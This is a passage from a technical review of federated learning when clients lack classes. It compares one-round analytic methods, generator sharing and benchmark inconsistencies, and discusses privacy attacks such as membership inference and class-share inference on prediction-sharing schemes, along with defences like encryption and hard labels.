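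### What the guarantee leaves open

The result is guaranteed to match pooled training of the same classifier on the same features, so it will be poor if that classifier is poor. On CIFAR-100, AFL's accuracy was 58.6% with a ResNet-18 encoder and 75.5% with the larger ViT-B-16, although both were pretrained on the same photos.

Even with the same features, ridge regression isn't always the best choice. FedDyn, which adds a correction term to each client's loss, reached 61.1% on CIFAR-100 when each client held ten blocks of single-class data and 59.3% with five, compared with 58.6% for AFL. Under stronger skew, FedDyn lost this advantage and scored 36.1%.

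Fanì and colleagues examined the limits of frozen features from MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, on two larger photo collections, Landmarks with 1,262 clients and iNaturalist with 9,275. Each client sent its sums only once, but with ten clients per round, collecting them all took 127 rounds for Landmarks and 928 for iNaturalist.

| Training | Landmarks | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
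| FedAvg, last layer only | 41.0% | 36.7% |
| Fed3R | 49.6% | 45.1% |
| Fed3R with 10,000 random features | 56.6% | 47.6% |
| FedAvg, whole network | 57.7% | 39.5% |
| FedAvg, whole network, then a new ridge classifier | 58.8% | 53.1% |
| Fed3R, then FedAvg on the whole network | 64.1% | 49.0% |
| Fed3R, then FedAvg on the encoder only | 59.6% | 50.8% |

The method in the third row passes the encoder's features through a fixed random non-linear function, the same for all clients, before computing the sums. This approximates kernel ridge regression, but A_k grows with the square of the number of features, reaching about 200 MB for 10,000 features.

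On Landmarks, training the whole network with FedAvg beat every version that kept the encoder frozen, so the frozen features were limiting accuracy. On iNaturalist, FedAvg on the whole network did worse than Fed3R. But when Fanì and colleagues replaced its last layer with a ridge classifier, which takes one more exchange of sums, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 53.1%. The features were therefore good, and most of the problem was in the last layer. The same replacement gained only about a point on Landmarks, and in a similar test there with SCAFFOLD, it lowered accuracy by 6 points.

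### Classifiers that are not linear

A linear classifier can't represent a rule such as "emphysema if exactly one of these two signs is present". Two later methods can represent such rules, and their results still don't depend on how the classes are divided among clients.

*Single-Round Scalable Analytic Federated Learning* introduces SAFLe, which replaces the linear classifier with lookup tables. Bacellar, Munir and colleagues (2025) describe three steps:

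1. Sort the value of each feature into one of a few buckets.
2. Shuffle the features in a fixed order and divide them into small groups.
3. For each group, use the combination of buckets to pick a row in a table. The row contains one score per class, and the model adds up the scores from all the tables.

With two buckets and five features per group, each table has 2⁵ = 32 rows. Picking a row is the same as multiplying the table by a vector with a single 1 and 31 zeros. If we join all these vectors into one long vector, the model is again a linear function of it, so clients can send the same two sums as before.

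With eight plain buckets per feature, a small change in a feature could select a completely different row, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 58.3%. Overlapping buckets, which give nearby values similar codes, raised accuracy to 70.6%.

*DeepAFL* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a deeper network one layer at a time. For each layer, clients send the two sums and the server solves for a classifier. Clients then compute that classifier's errors on their own images, pass their features through a random non-linear layer, and send sums that relate the new features to the errors. The server uses these sums to compute a correction, which clients add to their features before starting the next layer. Because the server uses only sums, how the data is split among clients still doesn't affect the result, but clients have to respond twice per layer.

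The table shows accuracy with a ResNet-18 encoder, which was the same for every split tested:

| Method | Rounds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 1 | 80.8% | 58.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepAFL, 20 layers | 41 | 86.4% | 67.0% | 62.4% |
| SAFLe | 1 | 90.7% | 70.6% | 64.6% |

DeepAFL gets most of its improvement from its first five layers, which already reach 64.7% on CIFAR-100. SAFLe needs only one round, but its long vectors make its messages large. To reach about 67% on CIFAR-100, SAFLe sent 70 MB per client, while DeepAFL sent 146 MB.

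The benefit of SAFLe's tables also depends on the encoder. The tables added 12 points to AFL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, but only about 2 points with ViT-B-16 or the older VGG11. Switching from ResNet-18 to ViT-B-16 raised AFL's accuracy by 17 points, more than either method added to it.

### When the labels are missing but the disease is present

In the multi-label X-ray task described earlier, a hospital that labels only pneumonia may well have patients with emphysema. Its X-rays are not valid examples of "no emphysema", so the server must not use them as such. *One Round Is All You Need* therefore solves for each disease separately, using sums only from the clients that label it:

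w_c = (Σ_{k labels c} A_k + γI)⁻¹ Σ_{k labels c} b_{k,c}

The vector b_{k,c} is the mean feature vector of the X-rays with disease c minus the mean feature vector of those without it. Averaging each group separately keeps the many healthy X-rays from dominating the fit for a rare disease.

An optional second round also uses the other clients' X-rays. Each client applies the first classifier to its own X-rays and turns confident predictions into pseudo-labels for the diseases it doesn't label. The server adds these at half weight. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on X-rays with and without a disease. Guessing gives 50%. FedIRM, a method for partly labelled medical images, was the best of the eight competing methods.

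| Classes unlabelled at each client | FedAvg | FedIRM | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 64.3% | 65.4% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| 3 of 8 | 59.6% | 64.8% | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| 5 of 8 | 50.0% | 63.7% | 69.0% | 68.0% |
| 7 of 8 | 50.0% | 59.7% | 68.5% | 66.0% |

The second round never helped, and it did the most harm when only one client labelled each disease. The paper suggests that a classifier trained on one client's labels is too weak to label other clients' X-rays reliably. It also points to another change in round two, when the server adds up A_k over all clients, including those whose X-rays may differ from the labelled ones. X-rays without a confident prediction then count as examples that should score 0.

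This second change may explain most of the loss. Dividing by group size makes the first classifier's targets very small, such as 0.01 for a disease with 100 cases at a client. A pseudo-label requires a probability above 70% or below 30%, which corresponds to a score above 0.85 or below -0.85. Unless the scores were rescaled, few predictions would have qualified.

One-round accuracy also falls slightly from top to bottom, because when fewer clients label data, there are fewer labels in total. Giving the same result as pooled training protects accuracy from an uneven division of the labels, but not from a shortage of labels overall.

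The choice of encoder made a larger difference. The results above come from a network pretrained on chest X-rays. With a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet photos, one-round accuracy was 63.8% with one class unlabelled and 59.7% with seven. With VGG19, also pretrained on photos, it was 58.1% and 52.8%, barely above guessing.

### Statistics for each class

CCVR, which Luo and colleagues proposed in 2021, repairs the last layer after ordinary federated training. Clients send the mean μ_c and covariance S_c of their features for each class c. The server draws artificial features from normal distributions with these means and covariances, then retrains the last layer on them. Fanì and colleagues caution that the result depends on the quality of both the encoder and the artificial features.

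These statistics contain everything that ridge regression needs. If a client has n_c images of class c, then

A_k = Σ_c n_c (S_c + μ_c μ_cᵀ)

and column c of B_k is n_c μ_c. CCVR's message is larger because it keeps a separate covariance for each class, though a client with only two classes has only two to send.

Class means alone are not enough. In tests by Fanì and colleagues, FedNCM, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean, scored 36.2% on Landmarks and 32.2% on iNaturalist, 13 points below Fed3R on both.

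### Sending a generator

All these statistics require a shared encoder, and a specialised field may not have a good one. *FederatedFactory* (Moleri, Internò and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by having clients send image generators. It is designed for clients that have one class each.

1. Each client trains a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images, on its own images. A client with several classes trains one model per class.
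2. It sends the trained model to the server once.
3. The server generates equal numbers of images of every class.
4. It trains an ordinary classifier on them.

In the peer-to-peer version, clients send their generators to one another. Each client trains a classifier on its own real images and generated images of the other classes. To classify a new image, the clients multiply their predicted probabilities and rescale the result.

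Training a generator on cats doesn't require pictures of anything else, so one class per client is no obstacle. Moleri and colleagues bound how much worse the server's classifier can be than one trained on pooled data. If a client's share of all the data is π_k, its generator's error, measured as a KL divergence, is at most ε_k, and no image's loss exceeds M, then the extra loss is at most

2M √(½ Σ_k π_k ε_k)

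The bound assumes that the classifier fits the generated images as well as possible. They then tested the method with one class per client:

| Dataset | Best weight-averaging method | Server version | Peer-to-peer version | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.1% | 84.3% | 90.6% | 94.7% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 22.6% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 91.2% |
| PathMNIST (colon tissue) | 31.2% | 67.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% |
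| RetinaMNIST (eye scans) | 43.5% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | 48.2% | 62.1% | 69.9% | 70.4% |

Moleri and colleagues write that their method recovers the accuracy of pooled training. The better version does so on three of the datasets, but it falls 4 points short on CIFAR-10 and 17 on PathMNIST. RetinaMNIST is weak evidence either way, because even pooled training is less than 4 points better than always predicting the most common class.

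The comparison with averaging is also unclear, because FedAvg scored 11.4% on CIFAR-10 in Moleri and colleagues' experiment but 44% in Zhao and colleagues' one-class test. The lower score may be partly due to Moleri and colleagues' use of a ResNet-50, which normally includes batch normalisation. Hsieh and colleagues found batch normalisation especially vulnerable to label skew.

The peer-to-peer scores are for all the clients' classifiers combined, as with FedCC. A single client's classifier may be much worse. In its training data, every image of its own class is real and every other image is generated, so it could learn to recognise its class by the lack of errors found in generated images. All test images are real, so such a classifier would predict its own class too often.

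Sending generators once takes far less communication than 200 rounds of FedAvg. On CIFAR-10, the total for all clients was 1.9 GB for the server version and 19 GB for the peer-to-peer version, compared with 359 GB for FedAvg. But the server version needed 37 times as much computation as FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and about 800 times as much on ISIC2019. This may be acceptable for a few hospitals with their own computing clusters, but not for phones.

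### Choosing a message

| Message | Rounds | Can clients use different models? | Does the result depend on the class split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (FedAvg) | Many | No | Yes |
| Predictions on public examples (FedMD) | Many | Yes | Yes |
| Two sums (Fed3R, AFL, SAFLe) | One message per client | No, they need the same encoder | No |
| Sums for each layer (DeepAFL) | 41 for 20 layers | No, they need the same encoder | No |
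| Class means and covariances (CCVR) | One, after ordinary training | No, they need the same encoder | Yes, through the encoder's training |
| Generators (FederatedFactory) | One | Yes | Indirectly |

Clients that need to keep different encoders can't use the sums, because feature 7 in one network doesn't correspond to feature 7 in another. Generators avoid this problem, since any network can train on the images they produce.

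However, a generator's quality depends on how many images of a class each client has. One hospital with 500 emphysema X-rays may be able to train a good generator, while ten hospitals with 50 each may end up with ten poor ones. With the two sums, it makes no difference which hospital has the X-rays.

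## How is the problem tested, and can published results be compared?

The accuracies quoted so far come from experiments with different networks, splits and amounts of training. Before using them to choose a method, we need to know how much of a score is due to the experimental setup rather than the method. FedAvg's scores are a good gauge of the setup's effect because almost every paper includes FedAvg as a baseline.

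### The usual datasets

Most researchers use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. When they give each client k classes, they often scale k with the number of classes in the dataset. Ye and colleagues, for example, gave each client one or two classes of CIFAR-10, 10 or 20 of CIFAR-100, and 20 or 40 of TinyImageNet, so a client always had 10% or 20% of the classes.

The k/C ceiling is then the same for all three datasets, but they aren't equally difficult. When clients had 10% of the classes, no weight-averaging method exceeded 12.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while several reached 15% to 22% on CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that a CIFAR-100 client has ten classes and must learn features that distinguish them, whereas a CIFAR-10 client has only one class. Those features may also help with the classes the client lacks.

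FEMNIST can be divided more naturally, by writer. Li and colleagues, in their study of data silos, used only its digits and randomly assigned the writers to ten clients. FedAvg scored 99.4%. Each client had about 34,000 images from many writers, so it is very unlikely that any client lacked a digit. The test measures how well a method handles different handwriting, and a high score is no evidence that it can handle missing classes.

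### NIID-Bench

Li and colleagues pointed out that the original experiments with FedAvg and SCAFFOLD each used only one way of dividing the data, which made results from different papers impossible to compare directly. They therefore built a common benchmark, NIID-Bench, with nine datasets and six ways of dividing them. By default, ten clients all take part in each of 50 rounds and make ten passes over their data per round. For images, they train a small network with two convolutional layers. FedAvg's accuracies were:

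| Dataset | One class per client | Two | Three | Dirichlet 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.8% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 11.2% | 77.3% | 80.7% | 88.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 11.1% | 80.2% | 82.0% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 49.8% | 58.3% | 68.2% |

They conclude that one class per client is the hardest setting, and that differences in image features or in the amount of data per client matter little. Most of the accuracy loss occurs when clients go from two classes to one. With two classes, FedAvg's accuracy is far above the 20% that a client could reach alone, but with one class it is at or near chance on every dataset except MNIST.

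The benchmark also shows that a useless model can have high plain accuracy. One of its datasets, adult, contains census records with two income classes. With one class per client, SCAFFOLD scored 23.6%, while FedProx, which penalises a client's model for moving far from the global one, scored 76.4%. Neither score varied between runs, and the two add up to 100%, so the FedProx model almost certainly predicted the more common class for every record and the SCAFFOLD model predicted the rarer one. If so, balanced accuracy would be 50% for both.

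Three runs are sometimes too few to rank methods. On Fashion-MNIST with two classes per client, SCAFFOLD averaged 42.8% with a standard deviation of 28.7 points.

### One baseline, many scores

With one CIFAR-10 class per client and ten clients, FedAvg's accuracy ranges from chance to 44%:

| Experiment | Network | Rounds | Local steps per round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, one pass, batches of 100 | Small convolutional | 500 | 50 | 43.9% |
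| Zhao and colleagues, five passes, batches of 100 | Small convolutional | 500 | 250 | 44.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues, one pass, batches of 10 | Small convolutional | 500 | 500 | 32.8% |
| Li and colleagues, ten passes, batches of 64 | Small convolutional | 50 | About 800 | 10.0% |
| Ye and colleagues, 20 passes, batches of 64 | ResNet-20 | 15 | About 1,400 | 12.7% or less |

Less training does not fully explain the low scores. A client took about 25,000 steps in total in the first experiment, about 40,000 in the fourth and about 21,000 in the fifth. The clients in the last two experiments averaged their models far less often, which might explain the difference, but other settings differed too. Zhao and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it over time. Li and colleagues used 0.01 with momentum, and Ye and colleagues used the Adam optimiser. Moleri and colleagues ran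 200 rounds with a ResNet-50 and still got only 11.4%. Finding the cause would require starting from one of these set-ups and changing one setting at a time.

Pre-training also matters, since it raised Zhao and colleagues' result to 61.7%. The papers differ even more on MNIST, where FedAvg with one class per client scored 92.2% in Zhao and colleagues' experiments and 29.8% in NIID-Bench.

Scores also differ between papers under the Dirichlet split. At a parameter of 0.05, FedAvg reached 62.9% on CIFAR-10 in Guo and colleagues' experiments, 37.6% in the paper that introduced FedLC, and 33.0% in Lu and colleagues' tests of FedLMD. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, several weight-averaging methods scored between 34.0% and 57.8%, all below Guo and colleagues' result for plain FedAvg.

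Part of this gap has nothing to do with missing classes. At the much milder setting of 0.5, FedAvg scored 91.5% in Guo and colleagues' experiments and 68.2% in NIID-Bench, so Guo and colleagues had better networks or training to begin with. Correcting for this would not make the papers agree. With two classes or two single-class blocks per client, FedAvg scored 67.0% in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, 52.2% in the FedLC paper, 49.8% in NIID-Bench and 44.6% in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Guo and colleagues' score is almost 8 points below the FedLC paper's under this split, although it was 25 points higher under the other.

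The Dirichlet parameter itself doesn't fix the difficulty, because its effect depends on the number of clients. Suppose researchers draw one list of shares per class. With n clients and parameter β, two random images of the same class end up at the same client with probability

(β + 1) / (nβ + 1)

With β = 0.05 and ten clients, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, two randomly chosen examples of a class have a 70% chance of being on the same client, and one client usually holds most of the class's examples. With 100 clients, the number Lu and colleagues used, the chance is 17.5%.

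### Networks, rounds and tuning

Comparing methods within one paper avoids many of these problems, but the ranking can still depend on the choice of network. Guo and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10 at a parameter of 0.05:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.5% | 55.4% | 62.9% |
| FedLC | 48.9% | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| FedRS | 57.5% | 66.9% | 63.2% |
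| FedNTD | 60.0% | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| FedLMD | 65.8% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| FedVLS | 68.3% | 68.8% | 75.7% |

FedVLS ranks first with each network, but its lead over FedLMD shrinks from 5 points with MobileNetV2 to less than 1 with ResNet-32. FedRS beats FedAvg by more than 11 points with ResNet-32 but does worse than FedAvg with ResNet-18. A paper that tested only one of these networks could have reported that FedRS works well or that it doesn't work, depending on the network.

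These figures are the highest accuracy each global model reached during training. Reporting the best round favours unstable methods. Suppose two methods both average 60% accuracy, but the standard deviation between rounds is 1 point for the first and 3 points for the second. If rounds were independent and their accuracies normally distributed, the best of 100 rounds would be about 62.5% for the first method and 67.5% for the second. Real rounds are not independent, so the bias is probably smaller, but under label skew FedAvg's accuracy on individual classes swings widely between rounds.

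Reporting the score from the best round can also hide a later drop in accuracy. When Guo and colleagues doubled local training to 20 passes per round, several methods, notably FedNTD, became less accurate late in training. Choosing the round on separate validation data would be fairer, but the server would need labelled examples of every class. The ten hospitals may not have such a set, in which case they would have to use the last round.

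Tuning can also favour one method. In NIID-Bench, Li and colleagues tried several strengths of FedProx's penalty and reported the best result. On MNIST with one class per client, FedProx scored 40.9% and FedAvg 29.8%, but FedProx's standard deviation was 23 points. With that much variation, the best of several settings would tend to beat a single FedAvg setting even if the penalty had no effect. Guo and colleagues ran most methods for 100 rounds with ten passes each but gave FedConcat the schedule from its original paper, so the methods in that comparison may also differ in how much training they received.

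### How realistic are the splits?

*Non-IID data in Federated Learning*, a survey by Jimenez, Solans and colleagues (2024), notes that how researchers divide a dataset among simulated clients strongly affects the results.

FedISIC contains skin-lesion images of eight classes, divided by the centre that took them, so it needs no artificial division. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (Leclercq, Bougleux and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test PAFP, which gives each centre small modules of its own that bring its features closer to a common distribution. The table shows balanced accuracy for centres training alone, for FedAvg and for the best version of PAFP. All three methods start from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

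| Centre | Images | Missing classes | Alone | FedAvg | PAFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,413 | 0 | 80.2% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| 2 | 3,954 | 2 | 75.5% | 55.9% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 3,359 | 0 | 70.7% | 67.1% | 64.4% |
| 4 | 2,258 | 0 | 70.2% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 814 | 5 | 64.2% | 23.6% | 63.6% |
| 6 | 437 | 2 | 35.7% | 55.6% | 62.6% |
| Average weighted by images | | | 75.6% | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| Plain average | | | 66.1% | 56.6% | 67.5% |

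Half of the six centres have every class, so missing classes are much less common here than in the standard tests. Moleri and colleagues' one-class test, which also used skin-lesion images from ISIC 2019, was far more extreme. On Zhao and colleagues' distance scale, the average for the six centres, weighted by size, is about 0.43, compared with 1.8 for ten clients with one class each. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg lost less than a point at a distance of 0.72.

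Yet FedAvg did much worse than training alone at centres 2, 4 and 5. Leclercq and colleagues describe the data as having mixed skew, because the centres differ in equipment, labelling practice and size as well as in their classes. Artificial splits of CIFAR-10 leave out most of these differences. The distance also gives little sign that centre 5 lacks five of the eight classes. It is only 0.46, because those five make up just 23% of all the images.

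Which method scores best depends on how the centres' results are averaged. When they are weighted by number of images, training alone is best. In the plain average, PAFP is ahead by 1.5 points, although it is worse than training alone at five of the six centres. Its whole advantage comes from centre 6, which has 437 images. PAFP's lead also depends on updating the centres' own modules every ten rounds. Its plain average was 65.3% with updates every two rounds and 63.1% with updates every 50, both below that of training alone.

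None of these scores measures how well a model recognises classes missing from its centre's data. Leclercq and colleagues tested each centre's own model after its last local training because they were interested in personalisation. A model trained only on centre 5's data, which has three of the eight classes, could score at most 37.5% on a balanced test of all eight. It scored 64.2%, so the test can't have covered all eight. We don't know whether any method enabled centre 5's model to recognise the five kinds of lesion missing from its data.

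Studies that use medical data don't necessarily divide it among clients in a realistic way. In *Benchmarking Federated Learning & Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification*, Aiersilan (2026) tested 13 federated algorithms on three-dimensional shapes, each given as 1,024 points. One dataset, ModelNet40, has 40 kinds of object. The other has four classes of head shape: a healthy control group and three forms of craniosynostosis, in which joints in a child's skull close too early. The head shapes are samples from a statistical model of patients' heads, not scans of individual patients.

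For both datasets, Aiersilan sorted the training examples by class and cut them into five equal blocks, one per client. With 80 training shapes in each of the four head-shape classes, two clients get a single class and three get two. Aiersilan chose this split as a deliberate worst case. The table gives the best accuracy over 20 rounds, averaged over three runs:

| Method | ModelNet40 | Head shapes |
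|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 92.3% | 100% |
| FedNova | 76.3% | 50.8% |
| FedProx | 71.0% | 75.8% |
| SCAFFOLD | 64.3% | 36.7% |
| FedAvg | 58.5% | 69.6% |
| FedAvg with momentum at the server | 4.1% | 25.0% |

FedNova and SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg on ModelNet40 but lose to it on head shapes. Aiersilan concludes that no algorithm is robust to label skew on both datasets. The head-shape results also have large random variation. FedProx's standard deviation there is more than 10 points, and its lead over FedAvg amounts to only five of the 80 test shapes.

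FedNova's design doesn't easily explain its results. It divides each client's update by the number of steps the client took, then scales the average back up, so that clients don't gain influence merely by taking more steps. In this test, all clients have equal blocks and take practically the same number of steps, so the scaling cancels out and FedNova should behave almost exactly like FedAvg. Instead, it is 18 points ahead on ModelNet40, where both methods varied by less than 2 points between runs. Some other difference between the two implementations probably explains the gap, and such differences could also affect comparisons in other papers.

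### Who gets the extra data?

Ye and colleagues' experiments compare prediction-sharing methods with weight-averaging methods, but the two groups differ in data, networks and number of models. A tenth of the training images became an unlabelled public dataset that only the prediction-sharing methods could learn from. However, half of the clients in those methods had a ResNet-14, while all clients in the weight-averaging methods had the larger ResNet-20. FedCC's accuracy of 67.3% is for ten models together, while FedAvg's is for one.

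Labelled public data can distort a result much more. Aiersilan also tested how well small student models could learn from a federated teacher, and trained the students on the full pooled training set. One ModelNet40 teacher, trained with SCAFFOLD in a separate set of runs, was only 8.5% accurate. A student whose loss included the correct labels as well as this teacher's logits reached 92.9%, while one whose loss used only the teacher's internal features reached 17.0%. The first student must have learned almost entirely from the labels.

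The head shapes gave the same result. With a teacher at the chance level of 25%, students scored between 93.8% and 100% under the six losses that included labels, and between 25.0% and 27.5% under the four that didn't. Across all 13 teachers, the students' accuracy under those four losses had a correlation of about 0.99 with the teacher's. To judge the federated model, Aiersilan therefore recommends removing the labels from the student's loss or using unlabelled examples.

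FedMD needs the same check whenever its labelled public dataset includes classes that the clients lack, because a client could learn a missing class during pre-training, before it receives any predictions. Li and Wang's subclass test avoided this problem because its public and private classes were different.

### What a fair test should report

To show that clients have learned to recognise classes missing from their own data, a paper should report:

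- Accuracy on each client's missing classes, separately from its own classes and before and after communication.
- Balanced accuracy on all C classes, for the global model and for each client's own model after its last local training.
- The scores of clients training alone and of a model trained on the pooled data, with the same network and starting weights.
- The number of classes each client lacks and the number of clients that have each class, with results for several random splits.
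- The last round, or a round chosen on validation data, with the spread over repeated runs.
- The accuracy of a model trained only on the public data, if there are any, and of the baselines with the same data and pre-training.
- The number of rounds, local steps and bytes sent, and the settings tried for each method.
- Whether each prediction comes from one model or from several, and whether "unknown" counts as a correct answer.

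## What are the privacy and security costs of sharing predictions?

Clients use federated learning because they can't share their data with each other. But when a hospital shares predictions to help other hospitals learn about emphysema, those predictions also reveal something about the hospital that sent them. Freire and colleagues reviewed 51 studies and found that 67% discussed privacy little or not at all.

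### Why predictions reveal less than weights

A client that sends predictions reveals only its model's outputs on the public examples, whereas one that sends weights gives the server the whole model to inspect and run on any input. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two using membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in a client's training data. The attacker was the server, which already had half of the client's training examples. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

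| Dataset | Attack on weights (FedAvg) | Attack on predictions (Cronus) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 77.1% | 54.6% |
| SVHN | 64.8% | 55.6% |

The figures for predictions probably understate the risk. In *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang used a stronger attack on Cronus and reached 78.5% on CIFAR-10 when clients had similar class shares, and 60.6% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The two studies used different networks and numbers of clients, so their results aren't directly comparable.

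Clients lose the advantage of sharing predictions if they also send their models, as they do in every round of FedDF and after the last round of FedCC.

### Which classes a client has

Shi and colleagues assume that the server follows the rules and chooses the public examples, as many methods allow. The server estimates the share of each class in a client's data by picking equal numbers of public examples from every class and averaging the client's predicted probabilities over them. This works because a network assigns higher probabilities to the classes that were common in its training data, even on pictures of other things. For example, one network trained mostly on cats and trucks assigned pictures of horses average probabilities of 57% for horse, 22% for cat and 7% for truck.

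In tests on FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus with ten clients, the attack estimated each class's share of a client's data. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, its largest error across classes averaged 14 to 18 percentage points, compared with 57 for random guesses. Classes that a client lacks entirely should be easy to spot, because local training pushes their predicted probabilities close to zero on every picture.

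A hospital's specialties may be public knowledge anyway. But for the drug companies that refuse to reveal which compounds they work on, this leak alone could rule out sharing predictions.

### Whether a given example was in the training data

In membership inference, the server tests whether a client trained on a particular example by adding that example to the public dataset. It takes the probability p that the client gives the correct class, computes log(p / (1 − p)), and compares this score with those of reference models that never trained on the example. An unusually high score suggests that the client trained on it.

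The server needs reference models that otherwise behave like the client's. If other clients have similar class shares, it can use their predictions. If not, it can distil 32 models from the client's own predictions on public examples. These imitate the client but have never seen its private data. The table shows how many training examples this second version identified on CIFAR-10 when the server allowed false alarms on 1% of other examples:

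| Dirichlet parameter | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.9% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% | 12.9% | 7.2% |

Label skew makes this attack harder. A client trained mostly on cat images is confident about nearly every cat, so an attacker can learn little from that confidence about whether a particular image was in its training data. The attack's success also depends on the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.1, it found less than 2% of training examples, barely above its false-alarm rate.

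How much the server learns also depends on what share of the candidates are real training examples. At the 12.9% rate for DS-FL, if half of 2,000 candidates are training examples, the server flags 129 of them and 10 others, so 93% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates are training examples, it flags about 13 of them and 99 others, so most of its flags are wrong.

Clients can reduce the leak by training for fewer passes. With DS-FL, cutting local passes from six to two lowered the share of identified examples from 15.4% to 8.1%. Clients can also withhold predictions on public examples that are in their own training data, but the server can then approximate each missing prediction from a distilled model or from the client's predictions on slightly altered copies of the example. In tests of these workarounds, the server still identified more than 4% of training examples,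 compared with 20% to 22% when clients withheld nothing.

### What the examples look like

In *Breaching FedMD*, Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) reconstructed faces from predictions. Each class was a person, and the attack was meant to show the server what the people in the clients' private photos looked like.

1. The server trains its own model on the public photos.
2. It trains a second network to turn a pair of predictions, one from the client and one from the server's model, back into the public photo that produced them.
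3. It works out what pair a private photo of the target person should produce. The client should be certain who it is, and the server's model should be much less sure.
4. It feeds this pair to the second network, which outputs a face.

An attack counted as successful if the face it reconstructed resembled the target's average private photo more than anyone else's average private photo or anyone's average public photo. With ten clients, the attack on FedMD succeeded for 63.5% to 79.0% of people, depending on the dataset. For DS-FL, whose public photos had no labels, the range was 15.0% to 62.5%.

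These results depend on conditions that favor the attack. The public data included altered photos of the targets, such as blurred pictures, pictures with masks or pictures from their youth. All models were small networks with a single convolutional layer. The attack produces a typical image of a class, not any particular private photo. That is a serious leak when the class is one person, but when the class is a disease such as emphysema, a typical X-ray doesn't identify any patient.

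### The server needs to know who knows what

To combine predictions well, the server has to give more weight to clients that trained on the class in the picture. But identifying those clients reveals which classes they hold.

In UWA, by Kovalchuk and colleagues, each client uploads a density model with one cluster per class, which reveals the classes it has. If the client has only one image of a class, the centre of that cluster is the model's output on that image. In FedCC, by Ye and colleagues, clients send the server "unknown" scores, and the server can use the scores for a picture of a cat to tell which clients have cats in their data. The better the clients' detectors work, the more clearly the scores reveal this.

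Ordinary predictions also leak a client's class shares, though less directly. For example, FedOL's class weights are the same average probabilities that Shi and colleagues' attack uses to estimate those shares.

One response is to add noise to the weights, as *FedAUXfdp* (2022) does for FedAUX. The noise makes it hard to detect any single image in the client's data. Noise strong enough to hide that the client has thousands of cat images would make the weights useless.

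Clients can also encrypt what they share. In *HE-OFT*, by Kanpak and colleagues, clients encrypt their last-layer changes and class counts. The server adds these up and divides by the total count for each class without decrypting anything. Even the totals have to stay secret, because nine of ten hospitals could subtract their own counts from the totals and learn the tenth's. The same approach could protect the ridge-regression sums, since the server needs only their total.

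In *HE-OFT*, no one sees the finished model, and a client that submits an encrypted query gets back only a label. Accuracy on five tasks was 61% to 79%, compared with 20% to 48% for a client alone. This was 85% to 96% of the accuracy that the same kind of model achieved without encryption. The bigger drawback is speed, since each query took 7 to 29 minutes on one processor core, or one to four minutes when a graphics processor was also used.

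### Sending only the predicted class

A client reveals less if it sends only its predicted class. *Little is Enough* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2023) bases its method, FedCT, on this idea. Clients label the public examples, the server takes a majority vote on each, and clients add the examples with the winning labels to their training data. Because clients exchange only labels, they can even use decision trees as their models.

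The table shows results for five clients with i.i.d. data. Vulnerability is the probability that a membership attack ranks a random training example above a random example not used for training, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Message | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Vulnerability | Pneumonia X-rays accuracy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (FedAvg) | 77% | 0.73 | 74% | 0.76 |
| Probabilities | 70% | 0.61 | 78% | 0.63 |
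| Predicted class (FedCT) | 77% | 0.52 | 78% | 0.51 |

Hard labels gave the best privacy here without reducing accuracy. Abourayya and colleagues caution that these results are averages, which can understate the risk to the most exposed examples. Hard labels can also reveal which classes a client lacks. If a hospital labels 5,000 varied X-rays and never answers "emphysema", it probably has no emphysema cases.

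Sharing predictions reduces accuracy when clients lack most classes. With ten clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, FedCT reached 62.5%, compared with 73.5% for FedAvg and 55.8% for sharing probabilities. Requiring 90% agreement instead of a simple majority raised FedCT to 73.6%. It isn't obvious how a client could learn a missing class under this rule. If all ten clients vote, nine have to agree, and clients that have never seen emphysema won't vote for it. The rule may help mainly by removing wrong labels.

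### Differential privacy

An attack's low success rate doesn't guarantee that a better attack would fail. Differential privacy does give a guarantee. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one record in its input changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, about 2.7 for ε = 1, and more than three million for ε = 15.

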